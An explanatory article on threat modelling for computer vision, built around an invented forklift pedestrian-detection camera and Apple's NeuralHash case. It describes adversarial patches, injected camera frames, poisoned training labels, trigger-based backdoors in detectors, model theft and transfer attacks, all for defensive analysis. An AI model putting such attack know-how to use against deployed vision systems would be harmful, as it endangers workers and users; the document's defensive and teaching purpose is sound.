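# Security by design for computer vision systems, and why vision models are often deployed without threat modelling

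## What do security by design and threat modelling mean for a vision system?

A computer vision system turns camera images into decisions, such as whether to stop a vehicle, admit a person or reject a part on a production line. Security by design means setting the system's security requirements and choosing its protections while engineers are still specifying and building it. As part of that work, engineers do threat modelling: they list what the system must protect, who could attack it and how, and what they will do about each threat. Large software companies have practised both for about two decades. Vision systems pose an additional problem because much of their input comes from the open space in front of a lens, where anyone can place an object.

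Some warehouse forklifts carry a camera that slows the truck when a person comes near. Forkliftaction's *Yale launches new pedestrian awareness system* (2025) describes one that detects pedestrians up to 16 feet (4.9 metres) away across a 110-degree field of view. It alerts the driver and, as an option, gradually slows the truck, much as lifting a foot off the accelerator would. The driver stays in control. Forkliftaction's *AI Motion* describes a camera that divides the space around the truck into green, yellow and red zones and can stop the truck when someone enters the danger zone.

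### From the lens to the brake command

The vision pipeline is everything between the scene and the action the system takes. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of camera security in autonomous vehicles, divides the camera side of the pipeline into four layers, which also apply to a camera on a forklift. The first is the physical world, including workers, shelves, shadows and glare. Light from the scene passes through the lens to the image sensor, whose pixels sit under colour filters, usually in a repeating square of one red, one blue and two green. The sensor converts the light to numbers, often line by line, and sends them down a cable. An image signal processor then reconstructs full colour, reduces noise and crops or scales the picture. The processed image goes to the application layer, where a neural network (the model) draws a box around each person it detects. Software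 in that layer can also send settings back to the sensor, for instance to change the exposure.

Ordinary code then compares the position of each box with the warning zones, decides whether to slow the truck, and sends a command to the drive and brakes. A badly chosen threshold in this code can make the truck respond wrongly even when the detector is excellent.

The pipeline also depends on where its data, models and updates come from. Automated Warehouse's *Hyster releases pedestrian awareness camera for lift trucks* reports that Hyster developed its detector with large numbers of photographs from worksites. Developers seldom design the network from scratch. In *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments*, Sutar, Maheshwari and Mittal (2025) trained two versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, to find pallets with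 the help of real warehouse images. Many developers also start from pretrained weights, the numerical settings from someone else's training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that organisations become more vulnerable to tampering as they rely more on such models. After delivery, software updates can replace the model or the code around it.

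A trust boundary is a point in the pipeline where data or commands arrive from a less trusted source. The forklift has at least five: the lens, the camera cable, the collection of training photographs, the downloaded weights and the update channel. A software engineer would recognise most of these from other products. The lens is unusual because light from the aisle enters it without any password or signature check.

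### Designing for an opponent

*Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and nine partner agencies, calls a product secure by design if it is built to give reasonable protection against malicious actors who try to gain access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. It recommends a threat model tailored to the product during development, and warns that manufacturers cannot add this kind of security later. The definition suits a server better than a camera, because someone who holds up a printed pattern in a warehouse aisle may control what a vision-guided truck does without gaining access to anything. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) gives an older definition that covers this case, asking designers to build software that protects itself and its information, and resists attacks.

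Microsoft developed the lifecycle in their title in response to two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, which hit its products in 2001, as the company's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) recounts. In January 2002, Bill Gates sent all employees a memo that made security a priority. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months from that January, while Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice* reports that the entire Windows division switched to security work in February. The security work on Windows Server 2003 began after its functions were complete, which Lipner and Howard call a historical accident. The Security Development Lifecycle, which became an integral part of development at Microsoft in 2004, moved much of the work earlier and placed threat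 modelling in the design phase.

Threat modelling is a little older. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, traces its use at Microsoft to about 1999 and organises it around four questions. Teams usually answer the first, "What are we working on?", by drawing the system and the data that flow through it. People often say "building" instead of "working on", but Shostack objects that this pushes a team to re-examine everything it has built rather than the part it is working on now. For the forklift, "What can go wrong?" has at least two answers: the truck fails to slow for a person, or it keeps slowing for people who are not there.

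A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, eliminating it, transferring it to somebody else or accepting it. The part it knowingly accepts is the residual risk. The last question is whether the team did a good job. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners, softens this in *What is threat modeling?* to whether the job was good enough. The team records its answers in the threat model, a document it revises as the product changes.

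### Two meanings of "threat model"

Machine-learning researchers use "threat model" much more narrowly, to mean a description of one attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lists the usual contents as the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The guide treats this description as essential because, without it, a claim that a defence works is hard to refute with a fair experiment. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, gives the clearer name "attacker model" as a synonym.

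*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) contains a typical attacker model. The attacker wants the person detector in a surveillance system to fail and can wear or carry a printed pattern in view of the camera. He knows everything about one detector and expects the pattern to work on others he has never examined.

The attacker model is often only a limit on pixel change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard version, in which the attacker may add to an image x any alteration δ whose size is at most ε. This is written ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p sets how size is measured. With p = ∞, a common choice, no pixel value may change by more than ε, for example 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still gets right under such alterations.

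This limit fits almost no one who might attack a forklift's vision system. A person in the aisle cannot edit individual pixels, and someone who has tapped the camera cable can replace the whole picture, so they have no reason to stop at 8 steps. Evtimov and colleagues came to a similar view after examining deployed machine-learning systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. The weaknesses they found were often in the programmed logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them.

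To engineers, a threat model is the record of a process that covers the whole system. The attacker model is one entry in that record. *ThreatGPT* (2025), a proposal for automating the process, lists the attacker model as a component alongside the assets that need protection. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that good security engineering makes clear which threats a system does not protect against.

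So a supplier can test a model thoroughly in the researchers' sense and still have no threat model in the engineers' sense. For example, the forklift's detector might have high robust accuracy at ε = 8 even though nobody has asked who can send updates to the trucks, what a truck does if its camera goes dark, or whether a life-size poster of a person would halt traffic in an aisle. The poster would not trick the model in the usual sense, because the model was trained on photographs to detect images of people.

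The setting also changes the threat, even if the attack succeeds as often as it did in the laboratory. Someone who wears a printed pattern to hide from a surveillance camera benefits from going undetected. If a forklift's vision system misses a worker because of a pattern on his vest, the worker is the likely victim, and the attacker, if there is one, is whoever gave him the vest. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* acknowledges more generally that the attacker in a paper is hypothetical and may not resemble any real one.

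### The main attacks

*Evasion* changes the model's input at the time of use so that its output is wrong. It does not require mathematics. NIST describes a 2022 case in which, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face recognition service.

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model err, often by a change that a person would ignore. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* writes it as

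f(x + δ) = o

where f is the model, x the original input, δ a small alteration and o the output that the attacker wants. For the forklift, x could be a frame that shows a worker, and o the answer "no person". Such inputs exist because training gives the model only an approximation of the true boundary between "person" and "no person". The attacker searches the neighbourhood of x for a place where the approximation is wrong.

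An *adversarial patch* is a visible printed pattern that causes errors when it is in view, such as a T-shirt print that makes a detector miss the wearer. The pattern reaches the software through the camera, so the attacker needs no access to the software itself. An *injection attack* feeds false images into the software in place of the camera's own. Kühr and colleagues cite a study that inserted manipulated images on the physical link between a vehicle's camera and its processor. An attacker could do the same to a forklift with a recording of an empty aisle.

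Other attacks happen before the product ships. *Data poisoning* is tampering with training data to damage or steer the resulting model. A dishonest contractor labelling the worksite photographs could mark crouching workers as background, and the detector would learn to overlook them. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. For example, the detector might find everybody except people with a certain yellow sticker on their helmet. Ordinary acceptance tests would be unlikely to reveal this because the model performs normally until the sticker appears. An attacker can plant a backdoor through poisoned data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can also supply a model that already contains one. Pretrained weights are an obvious way to do this.

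*Model theft* means copying what a model does without its owner's consent. A competitor could buy one forklift camera, show it thousands of pictures, record which ones trigger an alert, and train a second model on the results. Researchers disagree about what such a thief can realistically do. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) found that assumptions about the attacker vary greatly between papers on the subject.

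The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can inspect. NIST calls an attack *white-box* if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's structure and training data. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output and use the result to construct an adversarial example directly. A *black-box* attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, and so has to work by trial and error. This is slower but still feasible, since NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Many attackers fall in between, knowing the type of network, for example, but not its weights.

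A *transfer attack* avoids most of the queries. The attacker prepares the attack on a model they can inspect, then uses it against one they cannot. For example, someone could download a public YOLO detector, design a patch against it, and try the patch on a forklift whose software they have never seen. This can work because different models trained for the same task tend to learn partly overlapping boundaries, according to several studies that NIST cites. A stolen copy of the forklift's own model would be even better for preparing the attack. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

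### Why accuracy says little about security

A detector can also miss people because of water on the lens, motion blur or low winter sun. These are reliability problems, whereas security concerns failures that somebody is trying to cause. Protection against one sometimes helps with the other. Kühr and colleagues show that high dynamic range imaging, a technique for scenes that mix bright light and deep shadow, can also weaken attacks that blind a camera with a strong light. Yet their review of 42 security papers and 35 robustness papers found that researchers in the two fields work in parallel, with little awareness of each other's work.

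An accuracy score is an average over test images, which normally come from conditions the developer expected. Suppose the forklift's detector finds 99.9% of the people in its test set. If the test set resembles the warehouse, a safety engineer can use the remaining 0.1% to estimate how often the detector will miss someone by chance. That estimate doesn't cover an attacker, who looks for one condition under which the detector fails, however rare in the test set, and reproduces it whenever he likes.

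*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a detection system that accurately located volunteers as they walked in view, but failed to detect them at all when they put on printed patches. The patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, and still worked when the wearer turned up to 30 degrees to either side. This detector and one that resists such patches could have scored the same on a test set without patches.

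The remedies differ for the same reason. A developer whose detector fails in rain can collect rainy images, retrain, and expect the gain to last as long as the weather stays much the same. Against an attacker, the gain may be short-lived. Evtimov and colleagues describe projected images of pedestrians, stop signs and lane markings that caused an autonomous vehicle to stop or veer out of its lane. Retraining on such projections can often fix that weakness, but attackers then turn to another input that the developer did not foresee.

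## What does threat modelling a vision system involve, step by step?

The forklift camera can illustrate a full threat model, from listing what needs protection to deciding which events should reopen the analysis. Suppose a warehouse runs forty trucks with this camera. The site, its people and every score below are invented. Technicians adjust the warning zones through a service page, which they log in to over the warehouse Wi-Fi. The camera also saves short clips of near misses, which the developer collects to retrain the detector. The developer sends out new software every few months.

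### What the truck has to protect

The safety of people on foot is the first priority. The operator also needs goods to keep moving, and a truck that brakes unnecessarily costs money and tempts drivers to disable the camera. The clips need protection because they show workers' faces and routines. The developer wants to keep its model weights from competitors. After an accident, everyone involved needs an event log that nobody has altered.

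The team turns each of these into a requirement that somebody can check, such as "the truck slows whenever the camera delivers no usable picture". Requirements can conflict. This one protects people, but it also lets anyone slow a truck by taping over its camera. If the team notices this conflict during design, it can still choose a gentle slowdown over a full stop, or add a second sensor.

### Drawing the flow of images and commands

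Engineers usually draw a data-flow diagram. In its basic form, it shows external entities, processes, data stores and the data flows between them (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*). For the truck, the external entities include the driver, the technician, the contractor who labels photographs and the developer's update server. The processes are the image signal processor, the detector and the code that compares detections with the warning zones. The data stores are the weights, zone settings, clips and event log.

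The drawing shows the truck's five trust boundaries, from the lens to the update channel, and a sixth, the service page, which accepts commands from anyone who has the password. It also shows that near-miss clips from the trucks feed back into the training set, so a person who stages scenes in front of a truck this year can influence next year's detector.

The diagram needs to show the scene as another external entity, and the light from it as a data flow that crosses a trust boundary. An engineer used to ordinary software would probably start the diagram at the camera, because the data begins there. That would leave out the people in the aisle, and nobody would look for threats from them later.

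In its machine learning guidance, Microsoft tells engineers to change how they view trust boundaries, mainly because of training data. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack was unsure why this required a new view, since engineers could simply make sure they track all the boundaries. They can likewise track a camera's lens as one of the system's trust boundaries.

### Who might attack

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) distinguishes attackers by their access, which also suits the warehouse. Attackers with physical access can change objects in view or interfere with a sensor, those with remote access can manipulate signals and messages, and those with privileged access can modify stored data, models or settings.

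A prankster, perhaps a visiting lorry driver, has a few minutes of physical access to the aisle and wants to stop a truck. He can do little more than print a picture.

Insiders have more opportunity than outsiders. A technician knows the service password and may bear a grudge. A forklift driver who earns a bonus for each pallet moved may cover or tilt the camera to stop it from slowing the truck, without wishing anyone harm. This driver is probably the most likely attacker on the site, and a team that considers only hostile strangers would leave him out.

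A thief wants the goods, and the clips would show which aisles are quiet and when. A competitor of the developer has no interest in the warehouse, but it can buy a truck and study the camera for as long as it likes. The last attacker breaks into a supplier, such as the company that hosts the pretrained weights or runs the update server, and could reach all forty trucks at once without visiting the site.

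### Finding threats with STRIDE

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat, each of which violates one security property. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft. The team considers which of the six could happen at each element of the diagram.

| STRIDE category | Property it violates | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A false server poses as the developer's update server |
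| Tampering | Integrity | Someone shrinks the warning zones through the service page |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A technician denies changing the zones, and a shared password leaves no proof |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A thief downloads the near-miss clips |
| Denial of service | Availability | Tape over the lens stops detection |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A driver's account can open the technician's settings |

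A team using STRIDE can easily find stolen passwords and unsigned updates, because both are ordinary software weaknesses. An unsigned update is one that the truck installs without checking that it came from the developer.

Whether an analyst using STRIDE finds threats from the scene depends on whether the diagram includes the scene. If the diagram starts at the camera, the analyst checks the cable for tampering and finds that the frames arrive unaltered. This check misses a life-size poster of a person, because the frames showing it are also unaltered. If the diagram includes the scene, the analyst can identify the poster under "spoofing" and a bright lamp aimed at the lens under "denial of service".

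STRIDE alone gives an analyst no reason to suspect that a patterned vest could make a detector fail, because the wearer is real, the frames are genuine, and the software runs as written. Someone on the team has to know already that trained detectors can fail this way.

### Adding what is special about machine learning

STRIDE-AI tries to supply that knowledge. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, combine the six categories with failure mode and effects analysis, a method that safety engineers took from the military to aerospace and later to cars. The team works through four steps for each asset:

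1. List the asset's functions.
2. Note what each function needs from other assets.
3. Identify the defects that could impair a function, with their causes and effects. Each such defect is a failure mode.
4. Map the failure modes to STRIDE threats.

The method comes with prompts such as "What must the asset not do?" and "How could the asset be abused or misused?"

The training photographs, for example, are meant to show the detector the kinds of people it will have to detect. They fail if a contractor labels crouching workers as background, by mistake or on purpose. They also fail if every photograph comes from sites with yellow vests and this warehouse uses orange ones. Plain STRIDE would class deliberate mislabelling as tampering, but because it is designed to find attacks, an analyst using it could easily miss the accidental mislabelling and the difference in vest colour.

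Mauri and Damiani also redefine the security properties. A model is available, in their sense, only if its outputs reflect its intended purpose, so a detector that answers on time but overlooks crouching workers fails the availability test. Their definition of confidentiality is more exact. A training set f is confidential if an observer of the model trained on f can learn no more about any entry e than from a model trained on

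f − {e} + {r}

where r is a random entry that takes the place of e. For the truck, this means that nobody should be able to work out from the detector whether a particular worker's photograph helped to train it.

They tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. With it, they identified spoofing and tampering as threats to the stream of training data, and tampering and denial of service as threats to the trained model. The example shows how the steps fit together, but without a comparison group it cannot show that the method finds more threats than an experienced analyst would. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a healthcare case study, criticises this and other earlier work for failing to model the system properly or show how to analyse machine-learning and conventional attacks together.

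The near-miss clips show why the training data deserves this attention. Gupta and Passerone write a poisoned training set as

D′ = D ∪ Δ, with |Δ| ≤ ε

where D is the original data, Δ the samples that the attacker injects, alters or mislabels, and ε the most that he can manage. Someone who wants to ruin the whole model usually needs broad access to the data, whereas an attack on one chosen kind of input can succeed with a few well-chosen samples. In the warehouse, ε is the number of clips that one person could stage before somebody at the developer noticed. The team can put a rough figure on that.

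A checklist of only machine-learning attacks has the opposite weakness to plain STRIDE. It would cover evasion, poisoning, backdoors and model theft, but might not include a check for whether all forty cameras share a password. An intruder with that password can shrink the warning zones to nothing while the detector still finds every person in view. An unsigned update could replace even a detector that resists adversarial examples well.

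### Using a catalogue of known attacks

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of how attackers target AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at a given stage. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0. EC-Council, a training company, gives higher counts of 57 case studies and 170 techniques, the latter perhaps because it includes sub-techniques.

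The catalogue helps the team see an attack as a sequence. A transfer attack on the truck starts with somebody downloading a public detector and ends with somebody wearing a pattern in the aisle. The operator can't prevent the download but can control who enters the aisle.

ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so a team might rank it below one that has appeared in a real incident. Cunningham (2026), who works on the project, reports that users can now filter by this grade.

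Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends that teams assess the catalogue, because without a shared vocabulary they often overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. Using the catalogue can also become box-ticking if a team copies out its entries without considering the site. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, but much of its recent work concerns language models and software agents, which have little relevance to a forklift camera.

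### Ranking the threats

The warehouse team now has more threats than it can deal with at once. DREAD, an older method that accompanied STRIDE, rates each threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Mauri and Damiani note that the ratings are subjective and can lead to inconsistent results, so they use DREAD only for a quick first assessment.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates most of the work. ChatGPT first adapts a questionnaire to the system. The system's owner then answers questions about the system and one particular attacker, such as how easily that attacker could manipulate the model's inputs. The answers about feasibility and harm become numbers between 0 and 1. FRAME combines these with a map, drawn up with expert help, that links each attack to the conditions it needs and the harm it does. It then looks up success rates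 in a dataset of published experiments on similar models, calculates a score for each attack and ranks the attacks.

For the truck, the team would need separate questionnaires for the prankster and the technician, and the two rankings would differ. FRAME's main addition is the success rates, which the other methods leave to the team's judgement. But FRAME lists only attacks on machine learning, so it would leave out the stolen password.

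The table below uses a simpler calculation than FRAME's and includes both kinds of threat. **All the numbers are invented.** Ease and harm run from 0 to 1, and the score is their product.

| Threat | Attacker | Ease | Harm | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver covers or tilts the camera | Insider | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | Truck slows and alerts a supervisor; review the bonus scheme |
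| Stolen password used to shrink the zones | Insider, thief | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | Personal accounts; a minimum zone that no setting can override |
| False update replaces the software | Supplier compromise | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | Signed updates, tried on two trucks first |
| Poster of a person halts traffic | Prankster | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | Accept; driver reports and removes it |
| Thief downloads the clips | Thief | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | Delete clips after collection; blur faces |
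| Pattern on clothing hides a worker | Prankster, insider | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | Second type of sensor; site speed limit |
| Tampered weights or training photographs | Supplier compromise, insider | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | Record sources; check samples of labels |
| False frames on the camera cable | Insider | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Sealed housing; accept the remainder |
| Copy of the model | Competitor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Accept; contract terms |

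The two highest-scoring threats require no knowledge of machine learning. The scores are invented, so they aren't evidence about real warehouses, but the example shows that a list limited to adversarial examples could leave out threats like these.

Small disagreements can change the order considerably. If one analyst puts the ease of the clothing pattern at 0.6 instead of 0.2, its score rises from 0.18 to 0.54, the same as the stolen password's. Multiplication also gives rare disasters low scores. Tampered weights score only 0.10, although they could affect every truck on the same day. The team might therefore decide to protect against any threat with a harm of 1.0, whatever its score.

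### Residual risk, tests and reopening

Some risk remains after the responses in the last column. The team records it in plain words, with the name of whoever accepts it. For the clothing pattern, the entry might read, "A person wearing a pattern made to defeat this detector may not trigger a slowdown. Drivers must keep watching the aisle. The site safety manager accepts this risk until the camera or model next changes."

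The person who accepts a risk is often not the one who bears it. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, a critique of software that scans photographs on people's phones, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) advise security engineers to consider who has an incentive to protect a system and who suffers when it fails. Here the operator gains from faster trucks, but one may hit a worker on foot, so the workers' safety representative should see the entry before anyone signs it.

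Each response then needs a test that it could fail. Testers try an old password on every truck and try to install an unsigned update on one. They cover a lens and time how long the truck takes to slow. In a closed aisle, volunteers walk, crouch and wear printed patterns in front of a truck that cannot reach them, and the testers record on how many passes the camera fails to detect them. Someone who did not draw the diagram should also walk through the warehouse with it and look for what it leaves out, such as a mirror at a corner or a spare camera in an unlocked cupboard.

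The threat model also lists the events that should prompt a new analysis. A new camera changes the lens, the image processing and perhaps the cable, so the old test results no longer apply. A retrained model may have lost some of its predecessor's resistance to attack, and its new photographs have their own sources. A new site brings different attackers. If the operator moves ten trucks to a store that admits customers, the prankster has access all day instead of for a few minutes. An accident, a change of supplier or a relevant new entry in ATLAS should also reopen the analysis.

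### How well the methods work

STRIDE has the longest record. A descriptive study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, summarised by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, found that it was relatively time-consuming and that analysts missed threats. Mbaka and colleagues later found that written descriptions of the system and its threats sometimes helped people check an analysis more than the diagram did. For the forklift, a page describing a busy shift might therefore be as useful as a neater diagram.

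The newer methods have had less testing. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues screened 337 papers and kept eight that described suitable methods for AI systems. Six of those relied on case studies, one on a proof of concept and one on a usability study. None of these designs can show whether the analysed systems later suffered fewer successful attacks.

The researchers then applied three of the methods to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports with the help of language models. The system had seven data stores, 27 data flows and ten processes, three of which were assisted by language models. The three methods were a version of STRIDE for AI services; ADMIn, which organises threats by dataset, model and input; and ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that draws on ATLAS and another public catalogue.

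They compared the results with a list of ten common risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. Nine of the ten applied to this system. The STRIDE version found threats in three of those nine categories, and the other two methods each found threats in four. No method found supply-chain threats, although the company relied on models from an outside provider. All three also missed the danger of giving a model too much freedom to act.

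Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods after reading a report on the results. They ranked ThreatFinderAI first on all seven questions, including how much effort regular use would take. They had not used any of the methods, so their ratings are first impressions. To adopt one, they wanted templates, a short training session and a link to their existing task-tracking system.

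Some of these findings apply to vision. All three methods found data poisoning, which threatens a forklift's detector in much the same way. The supply-chain gap also applies, and may matter more, because many vision developers start from someone else's weights. Prompt injection, the use of crafted text to override a language model's instructions, does not apply to a detector that takes no instructions. The company's system also had no camera, so the study doesn't show whether any of the methods would have led a team to the poster in the aisle. One system, with categories that the researchers matched by hand, is also too little evidence to estimate how often such methods miss threats.

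The evidence for FRAME is broader, but of a different kind. Shapira and colleagues tested it on six applications, including an email security system, and report exceptional accuracy and close agreement with experts. This suggests FRAME could substitute for an expert at companies that have none, but the results don't show whether experts rank threats as real attackers would.

### Drafting a threat model with a language model

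Several tools go further and use a language model to write the threats. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, which takes a description of a system, adds current information about vulnerabilities and produces threats in the STRIDE categories. The evaluation compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The generated threats were easier to read than the experts' threats, and the similarity in meaning between the two sets was statistically significant. The tool also linked 85.4% of its threats to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks.

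These results are useful for a small company with no security staff. They are weaker evidence of completeness, because a set of threats can closely resemble the experts' set and still omit the most important threat. In addition, ATT&CK covers conventional attacks, so a good match with it is no evidence that the tool would identify a printed pattern as a threat. Language models have improved greatly since that evaluation, and a current one would probably do better.

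Even a more capable language model depends on the team's description of the system. If the team describes a camera, a detector and an update server, it may get back a competent list of threats to them. The model would suggest that a driver might cover the lens only if the team also mentioned the drivers' bonus scheme. A language model is therefore most useful after the team has walked the site, when it can suggest threats they missed.

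### A published threat model for vehicle vision

In a recent, larger-scale example, Gupta and Passerone begin with five classes of asset in a connected or autonomous vehicle's vision system: inputs, data, models, outputs and interfaces. To identify where attacks could occur, they start from sixteen known attack points in biometric recognition systems, which also use a sensor and a model to reach a decision. They map these points to the vehicle and identify three attack surfaces (data, models and inputs) and eight types of attack. Six types target data or models: poisoning, data theft, model extraction, corruption of the model's logic, attempts to find out who was in the training data, and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as power use. The other two, evasion and message interception, target inputs.

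Designers can use their comparison of how hard different sensors are to attack. Attacking a camera takes only a line of sight and something like a printed patch, which they rate as low capability. Attacking a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, requires a calibrated laser. Attacking radar takes radio equipment and medium to high capability. They conclude that inputs are the most exposed surface in practice, because an attacker can use cheap objects without any access to the model. Among attacks on the model, they consider corrupted logic the most direct danger to safety.

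This is reasoned judgement based on published attacks, and they did not measure exposure on real vehicles. They also could not rank threats for vehicles in general, because products differ so much. They report that Tesla relies on 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, while Waymo's latest system combines 13 cameras with four lidars and six radars. A patch that fools one camera would have very different consequences in the two systems.

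A forklift team could borrow Gupta and Passerone's lists of assets and attacks, but it would still have to add the attackers, scores, protections and residual risk. It should also list interfaces separately. Gupta and Passerone include them in the three surfaces, and a team that did the same could easily overlook the service page, where an intruder can change the truck's behaviour without touching the picture or the detector.

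### Apple's threat model for image matching

Companies rarely publish the threat model of a vision product, but Apple did in August 2021. It had announced a system to find known child sexual abuse images among photos uploaded to iCloud, and security researchers and civil liberties groups feared that governments could use it for surveillance. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that Apple released the threat model about a week after the announcement to address such concerns. Apple may well have done the analysis earlier, but outsiders could examine it only once the design was settled.

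The system used NeuralHash, a neural network that reduces a picture to a short fingerprint that should stay the same if the picture is resized or recompressed. A phone would compare the fingerprint of each upload with an encrypted list. Apple's servers could read the results only if an account passed a set number of matches. Human reviewers would then look at low-resolution copies.

Apple (2021) set out seven requirements and followed the data through each stage, from the creation of the list to the final report. The analysis covers suppliers and insiders as well as software. Apple assumed, for instance, that a child safety organisation might add a wrong image by mistake or under coercion. It would therefore use only fingerprints supplied by at least two organisations under different governments. All users would receive the same signed software, so that nobody could secretly give one person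 a different list.

The document also reports that NeuralHash produced three false matches in a test on 100 million other photographs. Apple assumed a higher rate of one in a million and set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. It called this assumption two orders of magnitude safer than the measured rate, but the assumed rate is about 33 times higher.

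The threshold of 30 matches is more than enough to protect against chance errors. If errors are independent, an account with a million photographs would have one false match on average, and the probability of 30 or more would be about 10⁻³³. This calculation does not apply to an attacker, because someone who can make one false match can make thirty. Apple recognised this and added a second, independent fingerprint check on its servers, as well as the human reviewers.

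Within 48 hours of the publication of NeuralHash's code, according to Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, anonymous people had made harmless images with matching fingerprints and released a toolkit for producing more. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) then tested the attack systematically in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. They tried to alter 10,000 ordinary images so that each would match an entry in a stand-in list of dog photographs, and succeeded with about 90%. Their experiment did not include Apple's second fingerprint or its reviewers, so it defeated only one layer of the design, and Apple had expected that layer might fail.

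They also found that ordinary image editing could often change a fingerprint enough to avoid a match. All seven requirements in Apple's threat model protect users from false reports, secret changes or loss of privacy, and none of them concerns a person who tries to evade detection.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues objected instead that two governments could collude over the list, and that Apple itself could lower the threshold or drop the two-organisation rule under pressure. They also thought the plan for outside audits was poorly specified. Apple promised in its document to refuse any request to add other kinds of image. That promise is a weaker protection than the encryption elsewhere in the design, whose mathematical guarantees don't depend on Apple resisting government pressure.

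Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, as IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) recounts. In a letter the following August, Apple (2023) wrote that it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". It argued that scanning would give data thieves new ways in, and that a search for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". It did not mention the false matches that researchers had produced. In 2021 Apple had listed pressure to widen the search as a threat that its design and its refusals would contain, but in the 2023 letter it gave that threat as a reason not to build the system.

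## How many vision systems are deployed without a threat model?

No survey appears to count threat models for vision systems alone, so any estimate has to come from surveys about AI in general. Most of those measure whether an organisation has some kind of security process for AI, which it can have without writing a threat model. Even so, the most representative of them suggests that most businesses with an interest in AI have no threat model for it.

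Surveys also count organisations, not systems. Suppose the developer of the forklift camera has an excellent threat model and sells to 500 warehouses, none of which has done its own analysis. A survey of warehouses would record 500 operators without a threat model, while a survey of developers would record one developer that has one. The developer's threat model can cover the weights and the update channel for every truck, but not a bonus scheme at one site that tempts drivers to tilt the camera. Many deployed systems may have a threat model that covers only some of their risks, and a yes-or-no survey question would not detect this.

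### What senior executives report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries between late August and the start of October 2025. Of these, 64% said their organisation had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% includes 40% who review their tools periodically and 24% who assess them only once. A single assessment would miss later changes to the forklift, such as a retrained detector or a move to a store that admits customers.

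The two percentages come from different groups of people, and the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 qualified respondents. Random samples of these sizes would seldom differ by more than about six points by chance, so chance can't explain a rise of 27 points. But the Forum doesn't present its respondents as a random sample, and a change in who answered could account for part of the rise.

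According to the World Economic Forum, the 2025 respondents included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other top executives, who together made up 68% of the sample. An organisation with a chief information security officer already pays someone to think about attacks, and many small firms do not.

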